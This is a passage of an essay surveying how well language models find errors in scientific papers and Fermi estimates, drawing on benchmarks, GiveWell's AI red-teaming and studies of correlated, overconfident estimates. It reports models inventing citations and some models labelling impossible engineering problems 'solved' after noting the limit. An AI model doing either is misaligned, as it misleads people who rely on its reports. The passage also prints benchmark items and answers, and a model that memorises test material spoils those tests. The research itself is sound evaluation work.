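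The paper's most quoted percentage was also easy to misread. A press release said that the researchers had found toxic flame retardants in 85% of analysed products. That was 17 of 20 products, which they had picked from 203 because they contained the most bromine. Those 17 are 8.4% of all 203. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who takes 85% as the share of black plastic products in shops that contain these chemicals overestimates it by a factor of ten. The paper described the selection, so to find the misreading, an auditor would have to compare the sampling method with the way people used the number.

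Liu and colleagues stand by their finding that recycled plastic can contaminate household goods. None of these errors refutes that finding, because it is based on measured concentrations. But the errors undermine the suggestion that people take in close to a worrying amount. With both corrections, the estimated intake is about 1/53 of the reference dose.

### The Black Spatula Project

The story prompted volunteers to start the Black Spatula Project, an attempt to find out how many errors language models can detect in scientific papers, how serious those errors are, and which models and prompts work best. More than 250 people joined its discussion groups within about five days.

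Volunteers gave papers to whichever model they liked and recorded the prompts and results in a shared spreadsheet. The project suggested using papers from WithdrarXiv, a dataset of withdrawn papers with the reasons for withdrawal, because volunteers could compare a model's flags with the stated reason. For other papers, someone with the right expertise had to check each flag, so the project advertised for experts. Running a paper through a model cost about 25 cents by an early estimate, so experts' time was probably the main constraint.

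The volunteers soon reported that a paper on dengue fever appeared to have grouped mild and severe cases wrongly, and they had many more flags that nobody had verified yet. But the project seems to have slowed down. In May 2026 its home page still recommended models from late 2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5, and gave no totals for confirmed errors or false alarms. Without those totals, we can't tell from the individual finds how reliable the models were.

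### Errors that authors had admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, got around the shortage of experts by collecting errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. They drew on WithdrarXiv and on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields, dating from 2024 onwards. Of these, 59 led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

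Ten models read the papers, including the figures, and listed every error they could find. A listed error counted as correct only if the model gave the right location and another model judged that it had described the known error. Each model read every paper eight times. The table shows the average results for five of the models.

| Model (spring 2025) | Precision | Recall | Errors found in at least one of four runs |
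| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 3.0% | 6.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

o3 found about 19 errors per run, among roughly 300 flags. Repeated runs found more errors, but fewer than they would have if the misses were random. If every error had the same one-in-five chance of being found in each run, four runs would find about 60% of them. They found 38%, so o3 must have missed many of the same errors each time.

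These averages understate how well models find numerical and mathematical errors. In 27 of the 91 cases, the error was a duplicated or manipulated image, and o3 found none of those in four runs. Of the 37 errors in equations and proofs, o3 found 63% in at least one of four runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36%, and none of the other four models in that comparison reached 5%.

The precision figures may also be too low, because the scoring treats any flag that isn't on the list as false, and a published paper can contain errors that its authors never noticed or admitted. To test this, experts checked the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had raised on a few of the withdrawn papers. They found only one real error missing from the list, so most of the flags scored as false probably were false, though the sample was small.

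That one real error was a wrong unit. A paper on porous materials gave the surface area of one compound as 1,606 square centimetres per gram, and Gemini pointed out that the unit should be square metres. The error makes the figure 10,000 times too small, or −4 on the logarithmic scale. Related compounds have surface areas about 10,000 times larger than the printed figure, and the paper doesn't describe this one as unusual. Under SPOT's rules, Gemini's correct finding counts as a false alarm.

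In the same paper, o3 flagged an inconsistency that looks just as convincing but is not an error. The text gives the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre, while the recipes use acid at 0.2 moles per litre, which is 12 to 33 times higher. That gap would be evidence of a scale error only if the figures measured the same thing. The lower figures describe the final mixture and the higher one describes the acid before the chemists add it, so both are correct. The paper never writes out the dilution, so an auditor has to infer it.

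The models also missed the error in a mathematics paper whose authors had withdrawn it because of a gap in the proofs of two main theorems. Both o3 and Gemini objected only to Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. o3 wrongly claimed that the paper had misquoted a known theorem. An expert suggested that the paper's unfamiliar form of the theorem may have misled the model, since the theorem rarely appears in that setting online.

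### Newer models and published papers

The models tested on SPOT are now well over a year old, and a more recent test suggests that newer models are much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a benchmark for finding errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Each paper in that last test had a single error from a fixed catalogue of types, which makes the task more constrained than SPOT, so 99% is not a reasonable expectation there. Still, o3's 21% on SPOT is a poor guide to what current models can do.

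In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five by going through the arguments himself. One of the five was his own paper, from 2023. He had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in its last section was correct, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol flagged the proof of one theorem as wrong.

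All five flags were correct, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If only 55% of such flags were right in the long run, the chance of five correct flags in a row would still be about 5%. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't report how many errors the AI missed in the other papers. Still, the contrast with SPOT is large. At o3's precision of 6.1% on SPOT, the chance of five correct flags in a row would be about one in a million.

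An audit of astrophysics papers in November 2026 had much more ambitious aims, and its results are disputed. Casey Handmer, who used Claude Opus 5.5, announced that the audit had covered 50,000 papers and found 872 major errors. Durrett (2026) points out in *In defense of astrophysics* that most of the papers went through only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and chatbot text, and that this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers, an average of 1.3 major errors per paper.

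Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to check some of the flags on papers he knew. The first flag was on a claim that simulations of galaxies agree with observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and didn't consider it an error. He also objected that the AI's correction relied too heavily on one method of calibration, which astronomers generally avoid using by itself. Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the paper, since he is an author of one of the papers that the audit lists as criticism of it.

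Torrey examined only a few flags and chose papers that he knew, so we can't estimate from his verdicts what share of the 872 are wrong. Checking a random sample of flags would give an estimate. Part of the difference from Castillo-Ramirez's results may come from the subject. A proof either describes a mathematical object correctly or doesn't, whereas a simulation can match observations to varying degrees. Rough estimates fall in between, because "7,000 × 60 = 42,000" is wrong, while an assumption that is off by a factor of two may be acceptable.

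Some kinds of numbers can be checked with hardly any judgement. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025) describes how Christmann used an AI-powered tool to analyse mass measurements in 3,000 files of supporting data from chemistry papers. Chemists calculate the mass that a molecule should have and then compare it with a measurement. Anyone can redo the calculation, so the check resembles the black plastic multiplication on a much larger scale. Christmann found systematic errors that nobody had reported. In some cases the calculated mass was wrong, yet the reported measurement agreed with it. A real measurement should agree with the correct mass, and Christmann asks whether some of the measurements were fabricated.

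Finding such errors matters partly because other researchers reuse published numbers. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used language models to count errors in published AI papers, points out that an unnoticed mistake can carry over into later work.

### GiveWell's criticism of its own estimates

The closest evidence on rough estimates comes from GiveWell, which directs donations to charities based on its estimates of how much good they do per dollar. These estimates combine many uncertain quantities, such as the share of parents who give a child all three days of a malaria medicine. In *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), GiveWell staff describe asking language models to criticise the research behind six types of programme.

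For each programme, the model received GiveWell's own report, some internal documents and an AI-written summary of the academic literature. The prompt then took it through these steps:

1. Write 20 to 30 possible criticisms without filtering them.
2. Check whether GiveWell's report already covers each one.
3. Judge how much each could change the estimated cost-effectiveness.
4. Choose the 15 that are newest and matter most.

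GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro between May and September 2025, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. GiveWell's researchers then read the criticisms and picked the ones worth investigating. They had already thought of some of these, but the documents they gave the model didn't mention them.

| Programme | Criticisms | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
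| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | not given | 3 | 0 |

In the five programmes with a count, 14 of about 85 criticisms (16%) were worth investigating and six (7%) were new. GiveWell puts the useful share at about 15%, where "useful" means worth a closer look, a lower standard than identifying a confirmed error. By December 2025, its staff had the informal impression that newer models had raised this share to around 30%, mainly by making up fewer details.

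None of the 17 useful criticisms concerns a unit, a power of ten or a mistake in arithmetic. GiveWell's calculations may still contain such errors, because the experiment was a poor way to find them. The prompt was to find considerations that GiveWell had overlooked, and staff had difficulty feeding the cost-effectiveness models, which are spreadsheets with several linked sheets, into the AI tools.

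Several of the model's useful criticisms are about evidence applied to conditions different from those it was collected in, a problem that is hard to test with planted errors. One was that none of the trials of water chlorination took place during severe floods, when mud in the water makes chlorine less effective. GiveWell has not verified how many of the trials this applies to. Another was that houses have improved since the trials of bed nets, so better housing may explain some of the fall in malaria credited to the nets. Of the 23 studies in the review that GiveWell relies on for nets, 18 date from before 2000.

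The model's other criticisms concerned how GiveWell measures a quantity. In the malnutrition programme, staff weigh children when they are admitted, often at their worst, and again when they leave. A child's weight varies from day to day, so some would weigh more the second time even without treatment. GiveWell agrees this probably makes the programme look more effective than it is, although the estimate also leaves out benefits other than weight gain. For the malaria medicine, the criticism concerned coverage, which is the number of children treated divided by the number eligible. Underestimating the eligible population makes coverage look too high.

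The models were much worse at judging how much these problems mattered. They often wrote that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" without a sound basis for the number. They also criticised data that GiveWell doesn't use and invented evidence. One model made the plausible criticism that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from investing in piped water, but supported it with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. A reader who rejected the criticism because of the false citation would have missed a useful point.

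*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a response on a forum, attributes these weaknesses to the process. Its author replaced GiveWell's single long prompt with a six-stage system of AI agents. Separate stages might well help catch invented citations, since checking whether a source exists is a narrow task. But Skepthical did not beat a single well-prompted call at finding numerical and mathematical errors, so more stages may not improve everything.

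Even with all the false leads, the process took only about 75 minutes of staff time per programme, mostly to read the criticisms. Over the five programmes with a count, that is roughly 27 minutes for each useful criticism and an hour for each new one. GiveWell plans to use the method selectively, mainly on newer areas that its staff have not yet studied in depth. On bed nets, one of its most thoroughly researched programmes, the models rarely produced a criticism that the staff hadn't already considered.

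## Does a model need to estimate well in order to check an estimate?

A model can find mixed units or contradictory figures without estimating well, because they are visible in the text. To find other flaws, it has to know roughly how large a quantity should be, and how precisely it has to know this depends on the quantity. Suppose someone estimates the number of piano tuners in a city. The city has 1 million households, one in 20 has a piano that needs tuning once a year, and a tuner does 10,000 tunings a year, so there is work for five tuners.

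A piano tuner who did 10,000 tunings a year would have to tune 40 pianos every working day, at 12 minutes each. Rejecting that figure takes little knowledge, because someone who can't say whether a tuning takes one hour or three still knows that 12 minutes is too short. The share of households with a piano is harder to check. If the true figure were one in 200, "one in 20" would look just as reasonable, and only an auditor who knew the rate to within a factor of ten would object.

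### When checking takes less knowledge than solving

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, school mathematics and questions of fact. The largest had 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The models tried to solve the problems and judged whether their own and other models' solutions were correct. Models that solved more problems also tended to judge solutions more accurately.

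Lu and colleagues measure how much checking helps by taking the share of accepted answers that are right and subtracting the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The checker accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of what it accepts is right, a gain of 22 percentage points.

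The gains were larger for mathematics and for puzzles such as Sudoku, where a finished grid is much quicker to check than to fill in. They were smaller for general knowledge and specialist science, where checking an answer "requires essentially the same knowledge as solving it". A Fermi estimate combines both kinds of task. A model can check the units and multiplication as it would check mathematics, but it needs to know facts about the world to check the factors.

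### How close do models' own estimates come?

The usual test of estimation is realFP, a collection of Fermi problems that Kalyan and colleagues published in 2021. At that time, a language model trained on such problems scored 0.21 out of 1, while answering "1,000" to every question scored 0.22. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) later tested three models on the same questions. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.50, which is what a model would score if it missed every answer by one and a half orders of magnitude.

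In the largest study so far, from November 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 realFP questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, single answers fell within half an order of magnitude of the truth on 12% to 34% of the questions, and missed by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%.

Better arithmetic did not fix this. In one experiment, when the models only listed the factors and a program multiplied them, the share of answers that missed by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that exact arithmetic doesn't help when the factors are badly chosen. If so, an auditor can find most of the errors in these estimates only with knowledge of the world.

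Frontier models seem to be much better, though the evidence is thin. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) put five realFP questions to three leading models from 2025, asking each question 30 times. The table shows each model's median answer.

| Quantity | Published answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly income worldwide | $11,428 | $14,000 | $14,200 | $12,000 |
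| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | $450 billion | $900 billion | $1,050 billion | $278 billion |
| Restaurant spending per person, relative to the federal deficit | $2,796 | $3,250 | $2,825 | $2,100 |
| Petrol that a car uses in its lifetime | 19,200 litres | 25,000 litres | 20,000 litres | 37,500 litres |
| Units of blood donated per day | 40,700 | 34,500 | 40,000 | 75,000 |

All 15 medians are within a factor of 2.4 of the published answer, so all would count as correct to the order of magnitude. But five questions is a small sample, and the models may have seen the answers in training, because they have been public since 2021. An auditor with this accuracy could catch a factor wrong by a power of ten, but not one wrong by a factor of two.

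### Errors that averaging leaves in place

One might hope to get a better auditor by asking a model many times and averaging the answers. Whether this works depends on how the errors are distributed, and Fortuna and Bertalanič split the logarithmic error of each answer into three parts to find out:

error = overall bias + shared error on the question + residual

The overall bias is the model's average error over all questions. The shared error is its average error on one question minus that bias, and it is the same for every answer to that question. The residual is the part of the error that varies between answers to the same question.

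Suppose a model answers two questions three times each.

| | True value | Answers | Errors, in orders of magnitude | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 1,000 | 25,000; 100,000; 400,000 | +1.4, +2.0, +2.6 | +2.0 |
| Question 2 | 1 billion | 25 million; 100 million; 400 million | −1.6, −1.0, −0.4 | −1.0 |

The overall bias is the average of +2.0 and −1.0, or +0.5. The shared error is therefore +1.5 on the first question and −1.5 on the second. The residuals are −0.6, 0 and +0.6 for both questions. For example, the first answer to the first question has an error of 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.6 = 1.4.

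The variance of the shared error is 1.5² = 2.25, and that of the residuals is (0.36 + 0 + 0.36) ÷ 3 = 0.24. The shared error therefore accounts for 2.25 ÷ 2.49, or 90%, of the total. Averaging the three answers to the first question on the logarithmic scale gives 100,000, which is still 100 times too high. The average size of the error is 1.5 orders of magnitude both before and after averaging, so the extra answers do not improve accuracy here.

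In the study, the shared part made up a median of 91% of the variance. Teams of thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been scattered evenly around the truth on every question, teams of that size would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Another way to express this is the number of independent answers that a team is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

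N is the size of the team, and ρ is the shared part of the variance. For N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, the result is 1.1.

In Brenne and Meske's tests of frontier models, a model's repeated estimates sometimes all erred in the same direction and sometimes fell on both sides of the truth. Besides the Fermi questions, they gave the models Amazon's share prices from 2010 to 2023, without naming the company, and asked for the average price in 2024. Claude's 30 answers were off by $41.63 on average, and their mean was off by the same amount, which can happen only if all the answers err in the same direction, in this case too low. Gemini's answers about blood donation were off by 17% on average, but their mean was off by only 1% because some were too high and others too low.

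### What shared errors would do to an auditor

If a model checks a factor by comparing it with its own estimate, any bias in that estimate will affect the check. All 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study gave estimates biased towards the middle of the scale, typically towards about a million. They tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion.

For one of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B, the fitted trend implies that when the true value is 10¹², the model will typically estimate about 4 × 10⁹, which is more than 200 times too low. Suppose an argument loses two powers of ten and gives this quantity as 10¹⁰. That figure is much closer to the model's estimate than the true value is, so a model that checked the argument against its own estimate would accept the error and reject the correct value.

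The trend holds only on average, and it explains a median of 17% of the shared error. Some pull towards the middle is also expected from anyone who is unsure of the answer. Stretching the estimates outwards doesn't easily correct this pull. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction on questions with known answers, and it removed the overall bias but left the pull in place.

Asking a different model is of limited help, because models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Across questions, the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, and this was still 0.60 to 0.69 after allowing for questions with extreme answers and for the tendency of estimates to shift towards a million. If one model drafts an argument and another audits it, the second may therefore miss a wrong factor that the first used.

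Lu and colleagues also found that the more a wrong solution resembled the checker's own, the more likely the checker was to accept it. They recommend using a checker from a different model family, but that might not help much on Fermi questions. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the errors of models from different families were correlated about as strongly as those of models from the same family.

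Newer models sometimes disagree widely. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had panels of simulated experts estimate the number of attackers in a cyber-risk scenario, starting from a baseline of 10. The GPT-5.1 panel's median was 27 and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel's was 175, while a human panel's figure was 30. Both AI panels gave the same kinds of reasons why the number could not grow without limit, such as law enforcement and market saturation. A reader who saw only one panel's reasoning could not have told that the other panel's median differed by a factor of 6.5. Comparing the panels reveals the disagreement but not which figure is closer to the truth.

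Exchanging answers did not remove the shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models revise their estimates over two further rounds after seeing their teammates' answers, a simple form of the debate that some researchers propose for overseeing AI. By the third round, the spread of answers within a team of five had shrunk by 93%, but the shared error was almost unchanged. The total error was only 2.1% below that of a single answer, although each team had produced fifteen answers.

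A second set of runs in this experiment came close to an audit. The models were told to use their teammates' answers only to catch "a concrete mistake" in their own work, such as a wrong unit or a dropped power of ten. Their errors fell by 0.02 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.03 when they revised without seeing any other answers. The results don't show whether the models made few such slips or failed to find them.

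Agreement between models can still be a reason to check a published figure that contradicts them. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models roughly agreed with each other but differed from the answer key by a factor of 30 or more. They found 29. Only four had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four, though that is a tiny sample. Most of the other questions were badly posed.

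It is uncertain how much of this applies to current systems. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no frontier models, and they switched off the thinking modes of the models they did test. They measured how well models produce estimates, not how well models judge someone else's. A model with the same faulty knowledge could check estimates better than these results imply if it looked up the factors it was unsure about, which the study did not test.

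### When the auditor is too confident

To decide whether a factor is implausible, an auditor needs a range of plausible values as well as a best guess. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested such ranges in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using FermiEval, a benchmark with 500 test questions from science olympiads. They asked models for an interval that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. On average, the 99% intervals contained it only 65% of the time.

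Asking GPT-4o-mini for higher-confidence intervals did not make them more reliable. When Epstein and colleagues asked for 90% intervals, 63% contained the truth, compared with 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. They suggest that a model reasons as if it had access to only part of the range of possible values, and so ignores the extremes.

Suppose an auditor flags every factor that falls outside the auditor's 99% interval for it, and that misses are independent. If the intervals are well calibrated, an argument with six correct factors would pass without a false alarm 0.99⁶ = 94% of the time. If each interval has only a 65% chance of containing the truth, the same argument would pass only 0.65⁶ = 8% of the time. Overconfidence can also hide errors, because a narrow interval around a wrong estimate may include a wrong value while excluding the correct one.

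This example probably exaggerates the problem, because a single factor is usually easier to estimate than the answer to a whole olympiad question. Epstein and colleagues also tested only small, inexpensive models and limited their replies to 256 tokens. But Brenne and Meske's larger models were overconfident too. On the five Fermi questions, their 90% intervals contained the published answer 81% of the time for GPT-5, 69% for Claude and 58% for Gemini. The models tended to give wider intervals when their errors were larger, so the width could help an auditor choose which factors to look up. Part of that pattern may exist only because some questions were harder than others.

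A statistical correction can make a model's intervals contain the true answer about as often as they should. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true answers fell outside a model's intervals on a set of questions with known answers. They then widened all the model's new intervals by a margin large enough to have covered 99% of those cases, and close to 99% of the widened intervals contained the true answer. The method works as long as the new questions resemble the old ones, so an auditor would need similar factors with known values.

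Widening a model's intervals doesn't make its estimates more accurate, however. The most accurate model in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, gpt-oss-20b, was off by more than eight orders of magnitude on about 9% of its answers. An interval centred on its estimate would have to extend eight orders of magnitude in each direction to contain the true value 91% of the time. RealFP includes some extreme quantities, which makes these errors larger than they would be for ordinary factors. But an auditor with intervals anywhere near that wide would never flag a lost factor of ten.

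A model's repeated answers can agree closely and still be far from the truth, so their spread is no substitute for a good interval. When Fortuna and Bertalanič made four models choose their words more randomly, the typical spread within a team rose from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but the models' average error was around two orders of magnitude.

### Knowing a limit without applying it

A model can also have all the knowledge it needs and still fail to check. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning turbine disks. In half of the problems, the load or speed exceeded the limit at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, so at least one requested quantity did not exist. The models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang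 and Wang also asked them, in separate questions, to calculate the limit itself.

| Model | Limits calculated accurately, of 10 | Possible beams solved, of 20 | Impossible beams rejected, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 19 | 0 |

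The bottom three models typically calculated the limits to within a few hundredths of a per cent, yet accepted beams with loads 10% to 30% beyond collapse. This was partly because the problems were ambiguous about which of two beam sections governs the strength at the middle support. But six of the beams were impossible on either reading, and each of the three models rejected at most one of those six. Some of Gemini's misses were calls that returned no answer.

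In many cases, the two Opus models had found the problem. In 27 of their accepted replies, they wrote that the load or speed was beyond the limit, or gave a limit below that load or speed, but still used the label "solved". A program that read only the labels would have missed the warnings in these replies.

Yang and Wang then wrote 80 new problems without the ambiguity, half of them impossible. When they asked for full answers, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs, even though its instructions were to decline if any quantity had no valid value. When they asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones. Gemini, which they tested only on the beams, also rejected every impossible design when asked this way.

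The judges for inequality proofs described earlier also did better when asked one narrow question at a time. This suggests checking a rough estimate by asking separately whether each factor could be as large or as small as claimed, instead of asking the model to judge the whole calculation. The beam problems are easier in one respect, because they supply all the data needed to calculate the limit. To reject a claim of 10,000 piano tunings a year, a model has to supply the limit from its own knowledge.

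## How can a test show that a model found the flaw and did not guess?

A model can correctly call an argument flawed without understanding what is wrong with it. The planted text may look odd, for example because it has more decimal places than the numbers around it. The prompt may imply that there is an error, which encourages the model to report something. The model may object to a step that is fine and still get credit for the right verdict. The answer key may also be wrong, so that the test marks a good answer as bad. All of these problems have affected published tests.

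### Decimal places that gave errors away

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models can tell if a company's financial statements are consistent. The statements came from the annual filings of 43 large US companies. Panda made altered copies by changing one figure, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Fourteen models judged 43 unaltered sets of statements and 62 altered ones.

Errors this small wouldn't matter in an order-of-magnitude argument, but the benchmark is useful here because Panda measured how much the look of the altered figures helped the models. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 detected all 62 altered sets and flagged none of the unaltered ones. In some explanations it checked the sums, but in others it pointed to the unusual decimals.

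Panda then rounded the altered figures to match the rest of each statement and ran the test again. Claude's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, still without false alarms, so it had needed the decimals to catch about 13 of the 62 errors. Qwen 3 235B's rate fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%.

Even the 79% may not come entirely from checking sums. The filings are public, so a model that has memorized a company's true net income could detect a changed figure without adding anything up.

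### A checklist that invited false alarms

The prompt in this test asked the models to check, among other sums, whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets. They often don't in the simplified statements the models saw, which leave out other assets. For Cisco, the three items come to $18.2 billion and the stated total is $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 reported this gap as an error. It flagged 41 of the 43 unaltered sets, and in 39 of those it had found a real but harmless discrepancy.

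Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 105 sets, 62 of which had been altered. Their detection rate was 100% and their precision was 59% (62 ÷ 105), the same as a program that always printed "error" would score. A clearer measure is the share of altered sets that a model flags minus the share of unaltered sets that it flags. This difference is zero for any system whose verdicts are unrelated to the errors.

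| System | Altered sets flagged | Unaltered sets flagged | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with rounded figures | 79.0% | 0% | 79.0 |
| Panda's rule-based checker | 51.6% | 0% | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 29.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 19.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 14.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 4.7 |
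| GPT-5.5 and six other models | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The prompt told GPT-5.5 to test relationships that the simplified statements break, so its zero doesn't show that it can't check accounts. Panda also wrote a prompt warning models that a statement may omit items, but hasn't published a comparison of models using that prompt. The scores count only the yes-or-no verdict, so a model that flagged an altered set for an irrelevant reason still got credit.

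Naming the kinds of error to look for can have a similar effect in whole papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the short prompt that did this raised the share of false flags on unaltered astrophysics papers from 1–9%, depending on the model, to 17–27%.

### When the answer key is wrong

The expert re-grading in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* shows how much a faulty answer key can distort a score. GPT-5.6-Sol initially scored 47.3% on 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. Physicists then reviewed the 98 questions on which the original grading had rejected all the model's answers in a separate run. They blamed the question or its key in 86 cases, the grading in four and the model in eight. After they removed the 86 faulty questions and corrected the grading, the model scored 78.7%.

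These two scores are for different sets of questions, so the rise doesn't measure how many answers the original key wrongly rejected. Removing 86 questions that the model failed could by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. The physicists also didn't review the questions marked correct, where a wrong key could have helped the model.

A benchmark on the theory of solids and liquids gives a fairer comparison. Experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and the same grading system scored GPT-5.6-Sol before and after these changes. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

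One of the wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam fails a very simple check. The question asks for the ratio

(1 − cos θ₁₄) ÷ (1 − cos θ₃₄),

where each θ is the angle between two stars as an observer sees them. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, but the key gives −√2. The model had answered 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which is correct.

Other questions lack information needed to answer them. One, about the energy of a magnetic system, doesn't specify which of two standard spin conventions applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Rough estimates can have the same problem. The answer to "How much water does a city use?" depends on whether industry is included, and an answer key with one number would penalise a model that used the other reading.

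Experts can also disagree about whether an error came from the benchmark, the grading or the model. Two reviewers independently judged this for 196 questions from four of the physics benchmarks and disagreed on 56 of them (29%). A third review settled those cases.

Tests of flaw-finding usually score answers against a list of known errors, so a genuine error that a model finds counts as a false alarm if it isn't on the list. This happened when Gemini corrected a surface-area unit. The list can also include errors that no reader could find. Panda found that 119 of the benchmark's planted errors changed a figure that didn't appear in the displayed statements, and excluded them from the scores.

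### Judges agree more when they have a key

Since expert time is expensive, many tests use language models as judges. These judges agree more when they have an answer key. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports the correlation between pairs of judges, which is 1 if they always give the same verdict and about 0 if their verdicts are unrelated. The correlations were 0.90 to 0.93 when the judges checked a review against a written record of a planted error to decide whether the review described it. They were only 0.32 to 0.58 when the judges had to work out for themselves whether a general criticism of an unaltered paper was valid.

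The judges may have agreed about most criticisms despite the lower correlations. Suppose two judges each reject 5 of 100 criticisms, and only two of their rejections are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100, but the correlation is only 0.37. They disagree about which criticisms are false, and a false-alarm rate depends on those judgments.

Judges may also be too generous even when they have a key. In all five disagreements in the human check described earlier, the judges credited a review with finding an error that the human checker thought it had missed. These extra credits raised the detection rate on that paper from 31.1% to 34.8%. The judges showed no sign of favouring reviews by models from their own company.

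### A contest without an answer key

In February 2025, QURI, a group that develops software for making estimates, offered $300 for the most interesting Fermi estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times, and the scores were averaged. Surprise counted for 40% of the total, and relevance, robustness and quality for 20% each. QURI could deduct points from entries that seemed designed to please the model.

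One commenter objected that an extreme result might be wrong. QURI replied that a surprising but poor estimate would lose points on the other criteria. But with these weights, an error that raises the surprise score by four points and lowers the robustness score by four still increases the total by 0.8.

The winning entry estimated that climate migration could lead to nearly 300,000 additional patents, worth about $148 billion over 30 years. *Evaluation Results*, which publishes the scores and the model's reasons, gives it 7.8 out of 10, ahead of entries with 7.6 and 7.4. The instructions defined 5 as the median expectation, but all eight entries scored above 5 for both robustness and quality.

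In all three runs on surprise, the model repeated the entry's figure of $4,582 per migrant, but its comments didn't address which migrants the figure covers. Dividing $148 billion by $4,582 gives about 32 million migrants. The entry also assumes that 15% of climate migrants move to centres of innovation. If the 32 million are that 15%, the value per climate migrant is about $690. The entry may define its figure clearly, but an auditor should check which group it used.

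The organisers first announced a different winner. A participant then found an error in the score calculation, and the organisers found more when they redid it. The climate entry's surprise score was much higher than they had reported, and correcting it moved the entry into first place. The contest had no entries of known quality, so nobody could tell from the scores alone that something had gone wrong. Scoring an estimate with a known flaw alongside a corrected version would have provided at least one check on the judging.

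### A sound estimate and its flawed twin

A direct test of auditing could consist of many such pairs. The following item is a proposed design, not a published experiment. Its question is how much electricity a town could get from rooftop solar panels.

| Step | Sound estimate | Flawed twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20,000 roofs are suitable for panels | 20,000 roofs are suitable for panels |
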